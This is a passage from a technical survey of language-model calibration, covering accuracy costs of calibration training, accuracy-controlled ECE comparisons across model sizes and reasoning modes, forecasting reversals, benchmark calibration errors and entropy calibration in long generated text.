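| Damani and colleagues, three mathematics sets | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, five mathematics sets | R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 62.1% | 61.0% | 1.1 |
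| Ni and colleagues, five mathematics sets | Qwen3-8B | 63.8% | 53.9% | 9.9 |

The choice of model doesn't explain the difference, because RLCR lost less than a point when Damani and colleagues used Qwen3-8B. Difficulty alone doesn't explain it either, because on the AIME 2024 problems RLCR lost 15.0 points in Ni and colleagues' test but only 0.6 in Wang and colleagues'. On MATH-500, which all three groups used, Ni and colleagues' loss was 0.4 points. Their largest loss was 22.3 points on AMC 2023, a set of 40 problems. RLCR's accuracy there was 63.5%, below the model's 69.8% before any reinforcement learning, which suggests that something specific went wrong in that run.

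Part of the accuracy loss may come from asking the model to state its confidence. When Ni and colleagues asked the ordinary GRPO model to state its confidence along with its answer, its average accuracy fell from 63.8% to 60.2%, and its accuracy on AMC 2023 fell from 85.8% to 74.0%. Nobody had trained this model for calibration, so the change of format must have caused the drop. The 3.6-point drop in average accuracy is more than a third of RLCR's loss and most of DCPO's.

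The advantage formula is another possible cause. Ni and colleagues divided by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, while Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues did not. Suppose all eight responses to a question are right, with stated confidences between 97% and 99%. Under the 1-or-0 reward, they all have an advantage of zero. Under RLCR, their rewards differ by less than 0.001, but dividing by the standard deviation turns these differences into full-size advantages. Training then reinforces some correct reasoning and discourages the rest, for reasons unrelated to its quality.

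No experiment has tested this explanation, and it doesn't easily explain the larger model's results. On Qwen3-14B, Ni and colleagues' RLCR run lost only 0.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.0 on each of the two AIME sets. Each figure also comes from a single trained policy, so some of the 9.9-point loss may be due to chance.

The experiments suggest that RLCR usually lowers accuracy by about one or two points, with a risk of a much larger loss. In Tan and colleagues' results, the largest loss with RLCR's reward was 2.1 points, which fits this estimate. CoCal avoids this risk because it leaves the policy's training unchanged.

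Wang and colleagues also propose a compromise called RLCM, which trains a two-layer probe alongside the policy and rewards the policy with a bonus when the probe is more confident at promising points in the policy's reasoning than at unpromising ones. RLCM's accuracy was 61.8%, close to the 62.1% of ordinary GRPO, and its ECE was 9.1%, compared with 13.0% for a probe trained on the GRPO model. RLCM needs extra generation during training, because the policy has to complete its answer several times from each point to determine which points are promising.

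### Predicting success before the model answers

A developer may want to know how likely a model is to solve a question before paying for a long answer. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (February 2026), Yang, Wu and colleagues compared ways to predict this for three models on seven datasets. They measured each model's success rate on each question from 100 responses, and scored each method by the squared difference between its prediction and that rate.

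The linear probes read the model's hidden states at the last token of the question. Running a probe takes less compute than generating one token of the answer. The alternatives included asking the model to state its chance of success, with or without a correction fitted to labelled questions.

| Model | Questions | Stated confidence | Stated confidence, corrected | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
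| OLMo 3 7B | TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.110 |
| | MATH-500 | 0.063 | 0.050 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.246 | 0.166 | 0.116 |
| | MATH-500 | 0.098 | 0.082 | 0.047 |
| gpt-oss-20b | TriviaQA | 0.120 | 0.081 | 0.103 |
| | MATH-500 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.022 |

The probes gave the best balance of compute and calibration, and were usually the most accurate method for the two smaller models. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, stated confidence did better on most datasets. Stated confidence takes more compute because the model has to generate it as text, but it doesn't require access to hidden states.

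A prediction made before the model responds is the same for every response to a question, so it can't show which responses are wrong. Ni and colleagues tested a version of CoCal that reads only the question. Its ECE was 12.4% on mathematics and 26.8% on the factual questions, compared with 10.3% and 10.4% for the version that also reads the response. The question-only version made its prediction in under 50 milliseconds, while generating and scoring a full response with the same software took one to four minutes.

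### What a small predictor can't do

Probes and CoCal need the policy's hidden states. A model's developer has them, as does anyone who runs an open model, but customers who use a model through a company's paid interface usually don't. They depend on the company to provide the predictor's output, or on the confidence written in the model's answers.

A separate predictor also leaves the model's own statements unchanged. After GRPO training, Qwen3-8B stated an average confidence of 97% on the five mathematics sets, although only 60% of those answers were right. CoCal's network gave the same policy's ordinary responses an average confidence of 64%, almost exactly their accuracy. A program can use the network's estimate to decide when to ask a person for help, but a user who reads only the model's text will still see the model's inflated confidence. Correcting that requires training the model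 itself, as RLCR and DCPO do.

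## Whether larger models are better calibrated

Larger models usually have a lower expected calibration error (ECE) even without being trained for calibration, so that training may have less error to remove. If a method removes 20 points of error from a small model, there might be only three left to remove from a large one. But much of the drop in ECE comes from larger models answering more questions correctly, and on hard questions even the most accurate models can be badly overconfident.

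### From vision networks to language models

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the large image classifiers of the day were overconfident and a small 1990s-style network was not, which suggested that size harms calibration. Later research weakened that conclusion, as Dogah (2026) summarises in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues found that vision transformers, a newer type of image network, tended to be better calibrated than convolutional networks on familiar kinds of images. Other researchers showed mathematically that having too many parameters is not the only cause of overconfidence, and found that larger models with more pre-training data tended to be better calibrated on unfamiliar images.

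In an influential early test of language models, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked models whether a proposed answer was true or false and used the probability of "true" as the confidence. According to *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), the test showed that models can sometimes distinguish the questions they answer correctly from the ones they get wrong. Later comparisons often found that larger models were better calibrated, though not on every task.

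### Why a more accurate model has a lower ECE

Suppose two models always state 100% confidence. The larger one is right 95% of the time and the smaller one 70%, so their expected calibration errors (ECEs) are 5 and 30 percentage points. The larger model scores better, but neither model's confidence helps identify which of its answers are wrong.

The same thing happens when confidence varies. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work out the effect for models that are overconfident in every bin. Let $a$ be a model's accuracy, $c_{\text{right}}$ its average confidence on right answers and $c_{\text{wrong}}$ its average confidence on wrong ones. The ECE is then average confidence minus accuracy, which equals the excess confidence on wrong answers minus the missing confidence on right ones:

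$$\text{ECE} = (1-a)\,c_{\text{wrong}} - a\,(1-c_{\text{right}})$$

A model that averages 95% confidence on right answers and 85% on wrong ones would have an ECE of 40 points at 50% accuracy. At 75% accuracy its ECE would be 17.5 points, even though it would be just as confident in its mistakes.

Real comparisons show the same pattern. Across 40 combinations of model pair and dataset, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE.

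### Three ways to control for accuracy

Their framework, Accuracy-Controlled Evaluation (ACE), dates from June 2026 and compares two models in three ways.

Instance alignment keeps only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Suppose the two models that always state 100% answer 100 questions. Both are right on 68 of them, and both are wrong on three. On those 71 questions, the models have the same accuracy, 96%, and the same ECE, 4 points.

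Distribution alignment keeps every question but reweights the stronger model's answers until its accuracy matches the weaker model's. If the accuracies are $a_{\text{strong}}$ and $a_{\text{weak}}$, the weights are

$$\frac{a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{strong}}} \text{ for a right answer}, \qquad \frac{1-a_{\text{weak}}}{1-a_{\text{strong}}} \text{ for a wrong one.}$$

In the example, each of the larger model's 95 right answers has a weight of 0.74 and each of its five wrong answers has a weight of six, so the right answers total 70 and the wrong answers total 30. Its ECE becomes 30 points, the same as the smaller model's.

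In candidate alignment, the researcher collects both models' answers to each question, then asks each model for its confidence in every answer, so that both models rate the same set. Two models that always report 100% confidence again receive the same score.

### What remains of the advantage of size

Yang and colleagues compared small and large versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss on five datasets. They measured confidence by asking the model for a number from 0 to 100, by taking the probability it assigned to "true", as Kadavath and colleagues had done, and by counting how many of ten responses agreed with the first.

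The table shows ECE in percent for stated confidence on the two largest datasets, with the smaller model's figure first. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. The table leaves out gpt-oss because the published controlled scores for its 120-billion-parameter version are identical in two comparisons that should use different questions and answers.

| Models and dataset | Accuracy | Raw ECE | Instance-aligned | Distribution-aligned | Candidate-aligned |
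|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B → 72B, TriviaQA | 41.4% → 71.7% | 32.8 → 20.6 | 27.0 → 27.6 | 32.8 → 40.0 | 28.4 → 18.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B, TriviaQA | 59.9% → 79.1% | 29.9 → 18.9 | 18.3 → 18.3 | 29.9 → 29.5 | 23.6 → 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → 72B, MMLU-Pro | 49.0% → 71.6% | 44.8 → 23.0 | 28.3 → 28.0 | 44.8 → 43.6 | 34.2 → 31.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B, MMLU-Pro | 31.6% → 57.6% | 57.3 → 28.5 | 49.4 → 34.1 | 57.7 → 40.2 | 47.5 → 28.5 |

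The larger model's raw ECE is 11 to 29 points lower than the smaller model's in every row. With instance or distribution alignment, this advantage nearly disappears in two rows and reverses in the first row. It stays large only for Llama 3.1 on MMLU-Pro, at 15 to 18 points.

Larger models still did better in all four rows when both models judged the same answers. Some of that advantage probably just comes from knowing more, since a model that can work out the right answer can also reject a wrong one.

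In 86 of the 120 combinations of model pair, dataset and confidence measure, at least one of the three controls reversed the raw ECE ranking. Many of these reversals involved differences too small to be reliable, and 31 remained when Yang and colleagues required both the raw and the controlled difference to be statistically clear. These totals include comparisons of reasoning modes as well as of model size. Reversals were much more common when the two models' accuracies differed by more than ten points.

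### Thinking and non-thinking models

Many recent models can reason at length before answering, and users can reduce this or turn it off. The next table compares the same model with less and more reasoning on MMLU-Pro, again using stated confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Raw ECE | Instance-aligned | Distribution-aligned | Candidate-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 70.9% → 85.6% | 25.1 → 12.6 | 11.4 → 12.7 | 25.1 → 26.1 | 19.1 → 16.3 |
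| Qwen3 32B | 76.6% → 88.6% | 18.1 → 10.5 | 8.0 → 10.0 | 18.1 → 21.0 | 13.7 → 14.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.8% → 86.7% | 12.1 → 7.9 | 4.9 → 7.7 | 12.2 → 19.0 | 9.1 → 9.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.2% → 88.2% | 6.6 → 6.3 | 3.2 → 5.0 | 6.6 → 9.0 | 6.7 → 6.1 |

More reasoning lowered the raw ECE of all four models but raised their ECE under both instance and distribution alignment. The improvement in raw ECE therefore seems to come from more correct answers rather than lower confidence in wrong ones. On TriviaQA, however, reasoning raised the raw ECE of Qwen3 32B from 25.1% to 28.9%, even though accuracy rose by ten points.

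### A calibrated model can fail the accuracy control

ACE's controls can make a strong model look worse calibrated than a weak one when both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose the strong model's confidence is always 90% and it is right 90% of the time, while the weak model's confidence is always 70% and it is right 70% of the time. Distribution alignment reweights the strong model's answers to an accuracy of 70% but leaves its confidence at 90%, so its ECE rises to 20 points while the weak model's stays at zero.

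This probably explains some of the published reversals. When confidence was measured by agreement among ten responses, Qwen2.5 72B had a raw ECE of 6.3% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 13.6% for the 7B model. After reweighting so that wrong answers counted for half the total, the 72B model's ECE was 19.4%. A model that is nearly calibrated at 72% accuracy will almost always look overconfident under that weighting.

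A reversal therefore means that the larger model's confidence doesn't fall far enough on its mistakes. It doesn't mean that the larger model gives users worse probabilities on that test, because raw ECE measures the calibration those users get. But if a model's low ECE comes mostly from its high accuracy, its ECE will rise when users ask harder questions and accuracy drops.

### Hard tests and easy tests

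Psychologists have observed this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. People are overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, because their confidence changes less than their accuracy does. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) registered their planned analyses, then looked for the effect in 11 language models from 2024 and 2025 (*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*).

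The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test and on judging whether given answers were false. On school science questions and reading comprehension, all the models except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, were underconfident.

Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject. The model is given a person's sex and current age, predicts their age at death, and gives a probability that the prediction is within a certain number of years. American life tables provide the true probability. Average confidence was 34% when the prediction had to be within one year, but the true probability was 10%. Average confidence was 81% when it had to be within 20 years, and the true probability was 92%.

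| Models on LifeEval | Average confidence | True chance of being right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 48.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 53.5% | 18.5% |
| Six models without extended reasoning | 66.5% | 52.8% | 15.0% |
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 3.7% |

The larger Llama model was slightly more accurate but much more confident, so its expected calibration error (ECE) was higher. This is only one pair of models on one unusual task, but it shows that larger models aren't always better calibrated.

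The reasoning models' advantage is harder to explain by accuracy, because the highest possible average score is 56.8% and the two groups scored within two points of each other. This seems to conflict with ACE's results on thinking, but the two studies made different comparisons. Yang and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same model, while most of the models in LifeEval also differ in size, age and training. LifeEval also involves a probability that a model can calculate, so reasoning may help a model set its confidence as well as choose its answer.

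The benefit of size also seems to shrink as questions get harder. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports how far stated confidence exceeded accuracy for 12 models. On standard tasks, the gap was 17 points for both 30-billion-parameter Qwen models, and 22 and 41 points for their 4-billion-parameter counterparts. On hard tasks, the gaps were 34 and 57 points for the larger models, and 35 and 63 points for the smaller ones. All 12 models were overconfident on the hard tasks, by 19.6 to 62.9 points.

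### Questions on which people disagree

Most calibration tests assume that each question has one right answer, but people often disagree about the label. Suppose 60 of 100 people say that one sentence follows from another, and 40 say it doesn't. A dataset usually records only the majority's answer. A model that always predicts the majority's answer with near-certainty is calibrated against those labels, but its confidence is far above the 60% of people who gave that answer.

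In July 2026, Dogah measured how much the choice of labels matters for temperature scaling, fitting one temperature to ordinary labels and another to the full distribution of human answers. The soft-label gap is the difference between the two resulting Brier scores, both measured against the human distribution. It was positive for all nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Dataset | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
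|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10H) | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Sentence pairs, first set | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 0.134 | 0.119 | 0.074 |

The evidence that the gap exists is much stronger than the evidence that it grows with model size. On photographs the gap grows by about a thousandth of a point of Brier score, and on the second set of sentence pairs it shrinks. The models were 50% to 53% accurate on that second set, where guessing among three options would give 33%, but Dogah calls this near chance and treats the set as inconclusive. Dogah still counts the first set as evidence for growth, although the largest model was only 53% accurate there too.

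On that first set, accuracy fell from 75% to 53% as the models got larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The largest language model had 340 million parameters, which is too small to support strong conclusions about current models. At any size, a temperature fitted to majority labels is still likely to leave confidence too high on questions with disputed answers.

### Forecasts that get worse as models improve

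More capable models can be worse at estimating a range of outcomes. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested this in *Is Capability a Liability?* with models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. The models read a series of numbers and forecast a later value by giving five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th.

Merrill and colleagues scored the models' forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule that adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. They then ranked the models by an index that combines many benchmarks and compared that ranking with the models' forecast scores. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models forecast better.

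| Series | Correlation between capability and forecast quality |
|---|---|
| Worlds from a strategy game, shortest horizon | +0.67 |
| Worlds from a strategy game, longest horizon | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics that end in a decline | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth that ends in a drop | +0.61 |
| US measles cases before the vaccine, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| US measles cases before the vaccine, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
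| US house prices from 2005, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Recent US influenza cases | +0.14 |

The reversal appears when growth is accelerating but the trend may suddenly break. More capable models detect the acceleration and extrapolate it further, which raises their 90th percentile while the 10th hardly moves. If the trend then breaks, the high 90th percentile incurs a very large penalty. The penalty for a 90th percentile that turns out too high is a tenth of the distance between it and the outcome. If an outbreak ends with 1,000 cases in a week, a forecast of 5,000 receives a penalty of 400 and a forecast of 50,000 receives a penalty of 4,900.

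Scores on yes-or-no questions may not show this difference. If both forecasters gave a 30% chance of more than 2,000 cases, both would have a Brier score of 0.09. On yes-or-no questions about the same game worlds, more capable models tended to do better, with a correlation of +0.45.

Merrill and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 at 70 and 405 billion parameters, before and after post-training, because the benchmark index does not measure size. On simulated epidemics at the longest horizon, larger size and post-training each made forecasts worse, and the two effects compounded. Post-training increased the error at least tenfold on 41% of the epidemics for the 70-billion-parameter model and on 63% for the larger one.

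Telling the models what the numbers represented helped with some data. For COVID-19 case counts, naming the country and the starting date changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. For hyperinflation, this context made no difference, even though the models could usually identify the crisis when asked. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise Brazilian prices, but it extrapolated the trend anyway and gave median forecasts about seven million times too high.

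These results concern one kind of series. The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because they knew the growth trend had broken, which makes aggressive forecasts look worse than they would on average. The measles data avoid that problem because they include every usable season from 1928 to 1962, but the correlation there is only moderate and its confidence interval almost reaches zero. The score also measures overall forecast quality, so it doesn't directly show how often the outcome exceeded the 90th percentile, which should happen 10% of the time if the forecasts are calibrated.

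### Calibration of the strongest models in 2026

The best recent figures for leading models come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Each model is instructed to give an explanation, a short final answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Another model then extracts the answer and compares it with the correct one.

The leaderboard reports a root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap across bins, so large gaps count for more than in the ECE. The table combines figures from *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) with figures from two versions of the leaderboard: Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (August 2025) and Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* (late 2026). The last column gives the approximate error of a model with the same accuracy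 that always states 100% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, December 2024 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| OpenAI's o3, April 2025 | 20.3% | 34 | 80 |
| Most accurate model, August 2025 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| Most accurate model, late 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| Second most accurate, late 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Third most accurate, late 2026 | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |

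Between August 2025 and late 2026, the leading model's calibration error fell by 11 points while its accuracy rose by almost 30. With the same gain in accuracy, the error of a model that always states 100% confidence would have fallen by almost 30 points. The lower error is therefore no evidence that the newer leader is more cautious. The newer leader is closer to constant certainty than the older one was.

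The second and third models in late 2026 have nearly the same accuracy, but one has an error of 20 and the other 51. Accuracy can't explain that difference, so training or some other choice by the developers must matter a lot.

Random numbers provide another comparison. If a model with accuracy $a$ stated a random confidence between 0% and 100%, its error would be about

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12} + \bigl(a - \tfrac12\bigr)^2}.$$

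Random confidence would give the most accurate model of late 2026 a calibration error of 29 points, but its actual error is higher, at 39. The second model's error is lower, at 20. The most accurate model's confidence could still be useful. If it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a fitted correction could remove much of the error.

Han and colleagues made the same comparison for o3. Its error was 34, far below o1's 83 but only slightly below the 36 that random confidence would have given o3. The main change from o1 was that o3's confidence covered the whole range instead of being nearly always high.

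On GSM8K's easy mathematics problems, o3 was underconfident. It was right 97% of the time with an average confidence of 84%, and its calibration error was 24. When Han and colleagues changed the prompt to ask o3 to explain its confidence, the error fell to 9, even though o3 didn't give an explanation. A small change in a prompt's wording can therefore have a large effect on a model's measured calibration.

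Humanity's Last Exam also overstates how overconfident models are in general use. It includes only questions that several leading models of the time had failed to answer, and confidence tends to be misplaced on such questions. But other tests also show that better recall doesn't make a model correspondingly better at withholding wrong answers. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first among the tested models on factual recall but only 15th on a measure of how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined or admitted ignorance. Models don't state their confidence on that test, so it measures a related ability rather than calibration itself.

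### How much room is left for a training method

An overconfident model's ECE can't exceed its error rate. If a model is right 95% of the time on a test, a calibration method can remove at most five points of overconfidence, but on a test where the same model is right half the time, it could remove up to 50. A method's benefit in points will therefore tend to shrink on any fixed benchmark as models improve, so a developer who wants to measure it fairly has to use harder questions for larger models.

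These comparisons can't show whether a calibration method still works at larger sizes, because none of the researchers trained the same models with and without one. Suppose a method halves the ECE at every size. If the ECE without it fell from 30 points to 5 as models grew, the method's benefit would fall from 15 points to 2.5, but it would be working equally well. If the benefit fell to zero instead, the method would have stopped working. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to train models of several sizes with and without the method, fit a temperature to each, and compare proper scores as well as the ECE.

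Existing results cover only parts of that experiment. DACA still helped at 70 billion parameters, but it corrects a model after training. CoCal had a low ECE at both 8 and 14 billion parameters, but the larger model is less than twice the size of the smaller one. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found almost nothing for recalibration to improve in the next-token probabilities of base models at any size they tested.

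## Whether scale fixes calibration in long generated text

The comparisons of model size so far cover short answers that are either right or wrong. A story or an encyclopedia article has no single right answer, but researchers can still check whether a model has the right amount of uncertainty while it writes one. Larger models are hardly better than small ones by this measure on ordinary prose.

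### Entropy calibration

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, introduced the test, which compares two averages. One is the model's log loss on human text. The other is the model's entropy on text it generates itself, which measures how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal:

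$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat Y \sim \hat p}\bigl[-\log \hat p(\hat Y)\bigr]}_{\text{entropy on its own text}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p^*}\bigl[-\log \hat p(Y)\bigr]}_{\text{log loss on human text}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the model and $p^*$ is the distribution of human text. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 failed the test badly. Its log loss on human text was equivalent to choosing among 23.7 equally likely words, compared with 61.2 for its entropy on its own text.

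Generated text becomes incoherent when its entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) give examples from Qwen2.5 14B continuing Wikipedia articles. In passages with less than 1 nat of entropy per token, the model listed one tropical storm after another or copied existing articles. At about 2.5 nats it wrote plausible prose, and at 5 or more it wrote gibberish.

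Entropy calibration differs from calibration on a single answer in two ways. First, it compares only overall averages, without grouping predictions by confidence. A model that ignores the context and draws every word according to its overall frequency is perfectly entropy calibrated, much like the forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. Second, the model's input is mostly its own earlier output rather than someone else's question. A base model's next-token probabilities can therefore be well calibrated on human text, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found, while its entropy rises on text it generates. Calibration on short answers can thus improve even while entropy calibration improves slowly.

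### How a small chance of error grows

Suppose a model normally has an entropy of 2.5 nats per token, but each token it writes has a 0.1% chance of derailing the text and raising the entropy to 5.5 nats per token from then on.

| Tokens written | Share of texts that have derailed | Average entropy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 2.56 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.79 |
| 500 | 39% | 3.68 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.40 |

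A short answer is almost unaffected, but most of the long texts go wrong. The entropy averages about 3.6 nats over all 1,000 tokens.

Pre-training does little to prevent a model from derailing, because the model is trained on human text and never has to continue from its own mistakes. If the model were perfect apart from a 0.1% chance of derailing at each token, its log loss on human text would be at most 0.001 nats per token above the minimum.

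Braverman and colleagues prove that a low log loss guarantees very little about long generated texts. If a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens is within 0.001 nats per token of the minimum log loss, their formula allows its entropy and log loss to differ by about 17 nats per token after 1,000 tokens. This bound rules nothing out, because even choosing every token uniformly at random would give an entropy of only 11.8 nats per token.

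### Why more training text helps so slowly

Cao and colleagues study a simplified model that derails whenever it generates a token that appeared exactly once in its training text. While few texts have derailed, the excess entropy is proportional to the chance $q$ of generating such a token. If more training text halves $q$, it also halves the calibration error.

How fast $q$ falls depends on how common rare words are. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the $i$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. For a large training set of $m$ tokens,

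$$q \propto m^{1/\alpha - 1}.$$

A thousand times more text cuts $q$ by a factor of ten when $\alpha = 1.5$, but only halves it when $\alpha = 1.11$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero and extra text stops helping, because new rare words appear almost as fast as the old ones recur.

Human prose has an $\alpha$ close to 1, which puts it in the slow regime. Computer code reuses a smaller set of common words and has an $\alpha$ of about 1.5.

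Real language models do more than count words, and a single unfamiliar word rarely disrupts their output. Cao and colleagues suggest that ideas and facts are distributed much as words are, so larger training sets always contain new ones that appear only once. This is plausible, but they don't test it directly.

### The measured exponents

Cao and colleagues tested 19 base models from four families: Pythia (410 million to 12 billion parameters), Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion). Each model read 128 tokens of a human text and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens, with 5,000 examples per dataset. They defined calibration error as the average entropy per token minus the average log loss on human text, and fitted a power law relating this error to model size.

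| Dataset | $\alpha$ | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.92 | +0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Programming solutions | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.20 | about −0.35 |

They summarise the results as an exponent of about −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. If the error is proportional to $N^{-0.05}$, halving it requires a model

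$$2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20} \approx 1{,}050{,}000$$

times as large. Starting from 70 billion parameters, that would be about 70 quadrillion. For code, a tenfold increase is enough.

The millionfold figure is very sensitive to the exponent. The newer families have an exponent of −0.13, so a 200-fold increase in model size would halve their error. Qwen2.5's largest model is 144 times the size of its smallest, so it should have a little over half the smallest model's error on prose. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families improve faster because their training data changed, especially in a late stage of training that used better and less varied text. If so, developers may gain more from choosing different data than from adding parameters.

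The simplified theory correctly predicts that calibration improves faster on code than on prose. But it predicts different exponents for articles and stories, and the measured exponents are about the same. Its formula doesn't strictly apply to articles, because their $\alpha$ is below 1 and the probabilities of an unlimited vocabulary then can't sum to one. The theory also concerns the amount of training text, but all the Pythia models were trained on the same amount. Three datasets are too few to confirm the link.

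### Larger models still complete longer tasks

A model can become more reliable over many steps even if its entropy on open-ended prose remains too high. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but the larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns.

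When every step of a task must be right, small improvements in accuracy per step matter a great deal. A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one with 99.9% has an even chance of completing 693.

Models also made more mistakes in later turns when Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the earlier ones, and increasing model size did not solve the problem. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected, so they can apparently recover from at least some of the errors that accumulate in their context. In a single turn, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

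### What truncation gives up

Developers usually keep generated text coherent by truncating the distribution, which means removing unlikely tokens or reducing their probability. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the likely tokens.

Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to a common next word and 5% to each of two unusual words. One unusual word leads to a good sentence, and the other derails the text. Top-p sampling at 0.9 removes both, while a temperature of 0.8 reduces each from 5% to 2.6%. Either method makes the text safer, but also suppresses a good sentence that a person might have written.

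Cao and colleagues measured diversity by log loss on human text, because a model can only score well if it gives reasonable probability to everything people write. Temperatures between 0.8 and 0.95 reduced entropy but raised log loss. The temperature that removed the calibration error was similar for small and large models, which may explain why developers truncate both by similar amounts.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, generally had the same two effects. The largest Qwen2.5 models ended up with too little entropy. Instruction tuning seemed to increase Llama 3's calibration error, but Cao and colleagues suspect that this came from a problem with the settings for splitting text into tokens.

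Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found that post-training cut the effective number of next-token choices by a factor of two to five. With top-p sampling at 0.9, entropy often fell rather than rose as the text got longer. The top-p truncation probably explains much of the difference from Cao and colleagues' results, though the tasks also differed.

Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) found in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* that, controlling for text length, entropy correlated nearly three times as strongly with variety of meaning after fine-tuning. So when tuning lowers a model's entropy, the model may lose many alternative wordings but fewer alternative meanings. Log loss on human text can't distinguish a loss of wordings from a loss of meanings.

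### Calibration without the trade-off

Braverman and colleagues showed that a developer can, in theory, reduce entropy without raising log loss by applying the temperature to the probabilities of whole texts instead of individual tokens. But this requires a sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{5107}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens.

Cao and colleagues replace the sum with a prediction. For each candidate token $y_t$, let $F(y_t)$ be the future entropy, meaning the total entropy of the rest of the text if the model chooses that token. The adjusted probability is

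$$\tilde p(y_t) \propto \hat p(y_t)^{1+a_t}\, e^{-a_t F(y_t)},$$

where $a_t$ is a fitted weight for position $t$. With a positive weight, tokens that lead to unusually uncertain text become less likely.

In the three-word example, suppose the future entropy over the next ten tokens is 25 nats after either good word and 55 nats after the one that derails the text. The last column uses a weight of 0.1.

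| Next word | Original | Temperature 0.8 | Top-p 0.9 | Future-entropy adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 94.9% | 100% | 95.8% |
| Unusual but good | 5% | 2.6% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Derails the text | 5% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.2% |

The adjustment nearly eliminates the harmful word and keeps most of the probability of the good one.

The fitting procedure starts at the end of the text:

1. Choose the weight for the last token that gives the lowest log loss on human text.
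2. Move back one position. For many human-written openings and every possible next token, let the adjusted model finish the text several times and measure the entropy of the continuations.
3. Train a predictor of that entropy, and use it to choose the weight for the current position.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the first token.

The procedure can't make log loss worse, because it chooses the weight with the lowest log loss and a weight of zero leaves the model unchanged. At the chosen weight, the expected total log loss of the finished text is the same whether a person or the model chose the current token. The expected log loss therefore stays the same as the human text is replaced with the model's text one token at a time. Since the model's entropy is its expected log loss on its own text, its entropy equals its log loss on human text.

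If each predictor has an average error of at most $\delta$ and the weights are exactly optimal, the remaining calibration error is at most $2\delta$ per token.

### The future-entropy predictor as an auxiliary model

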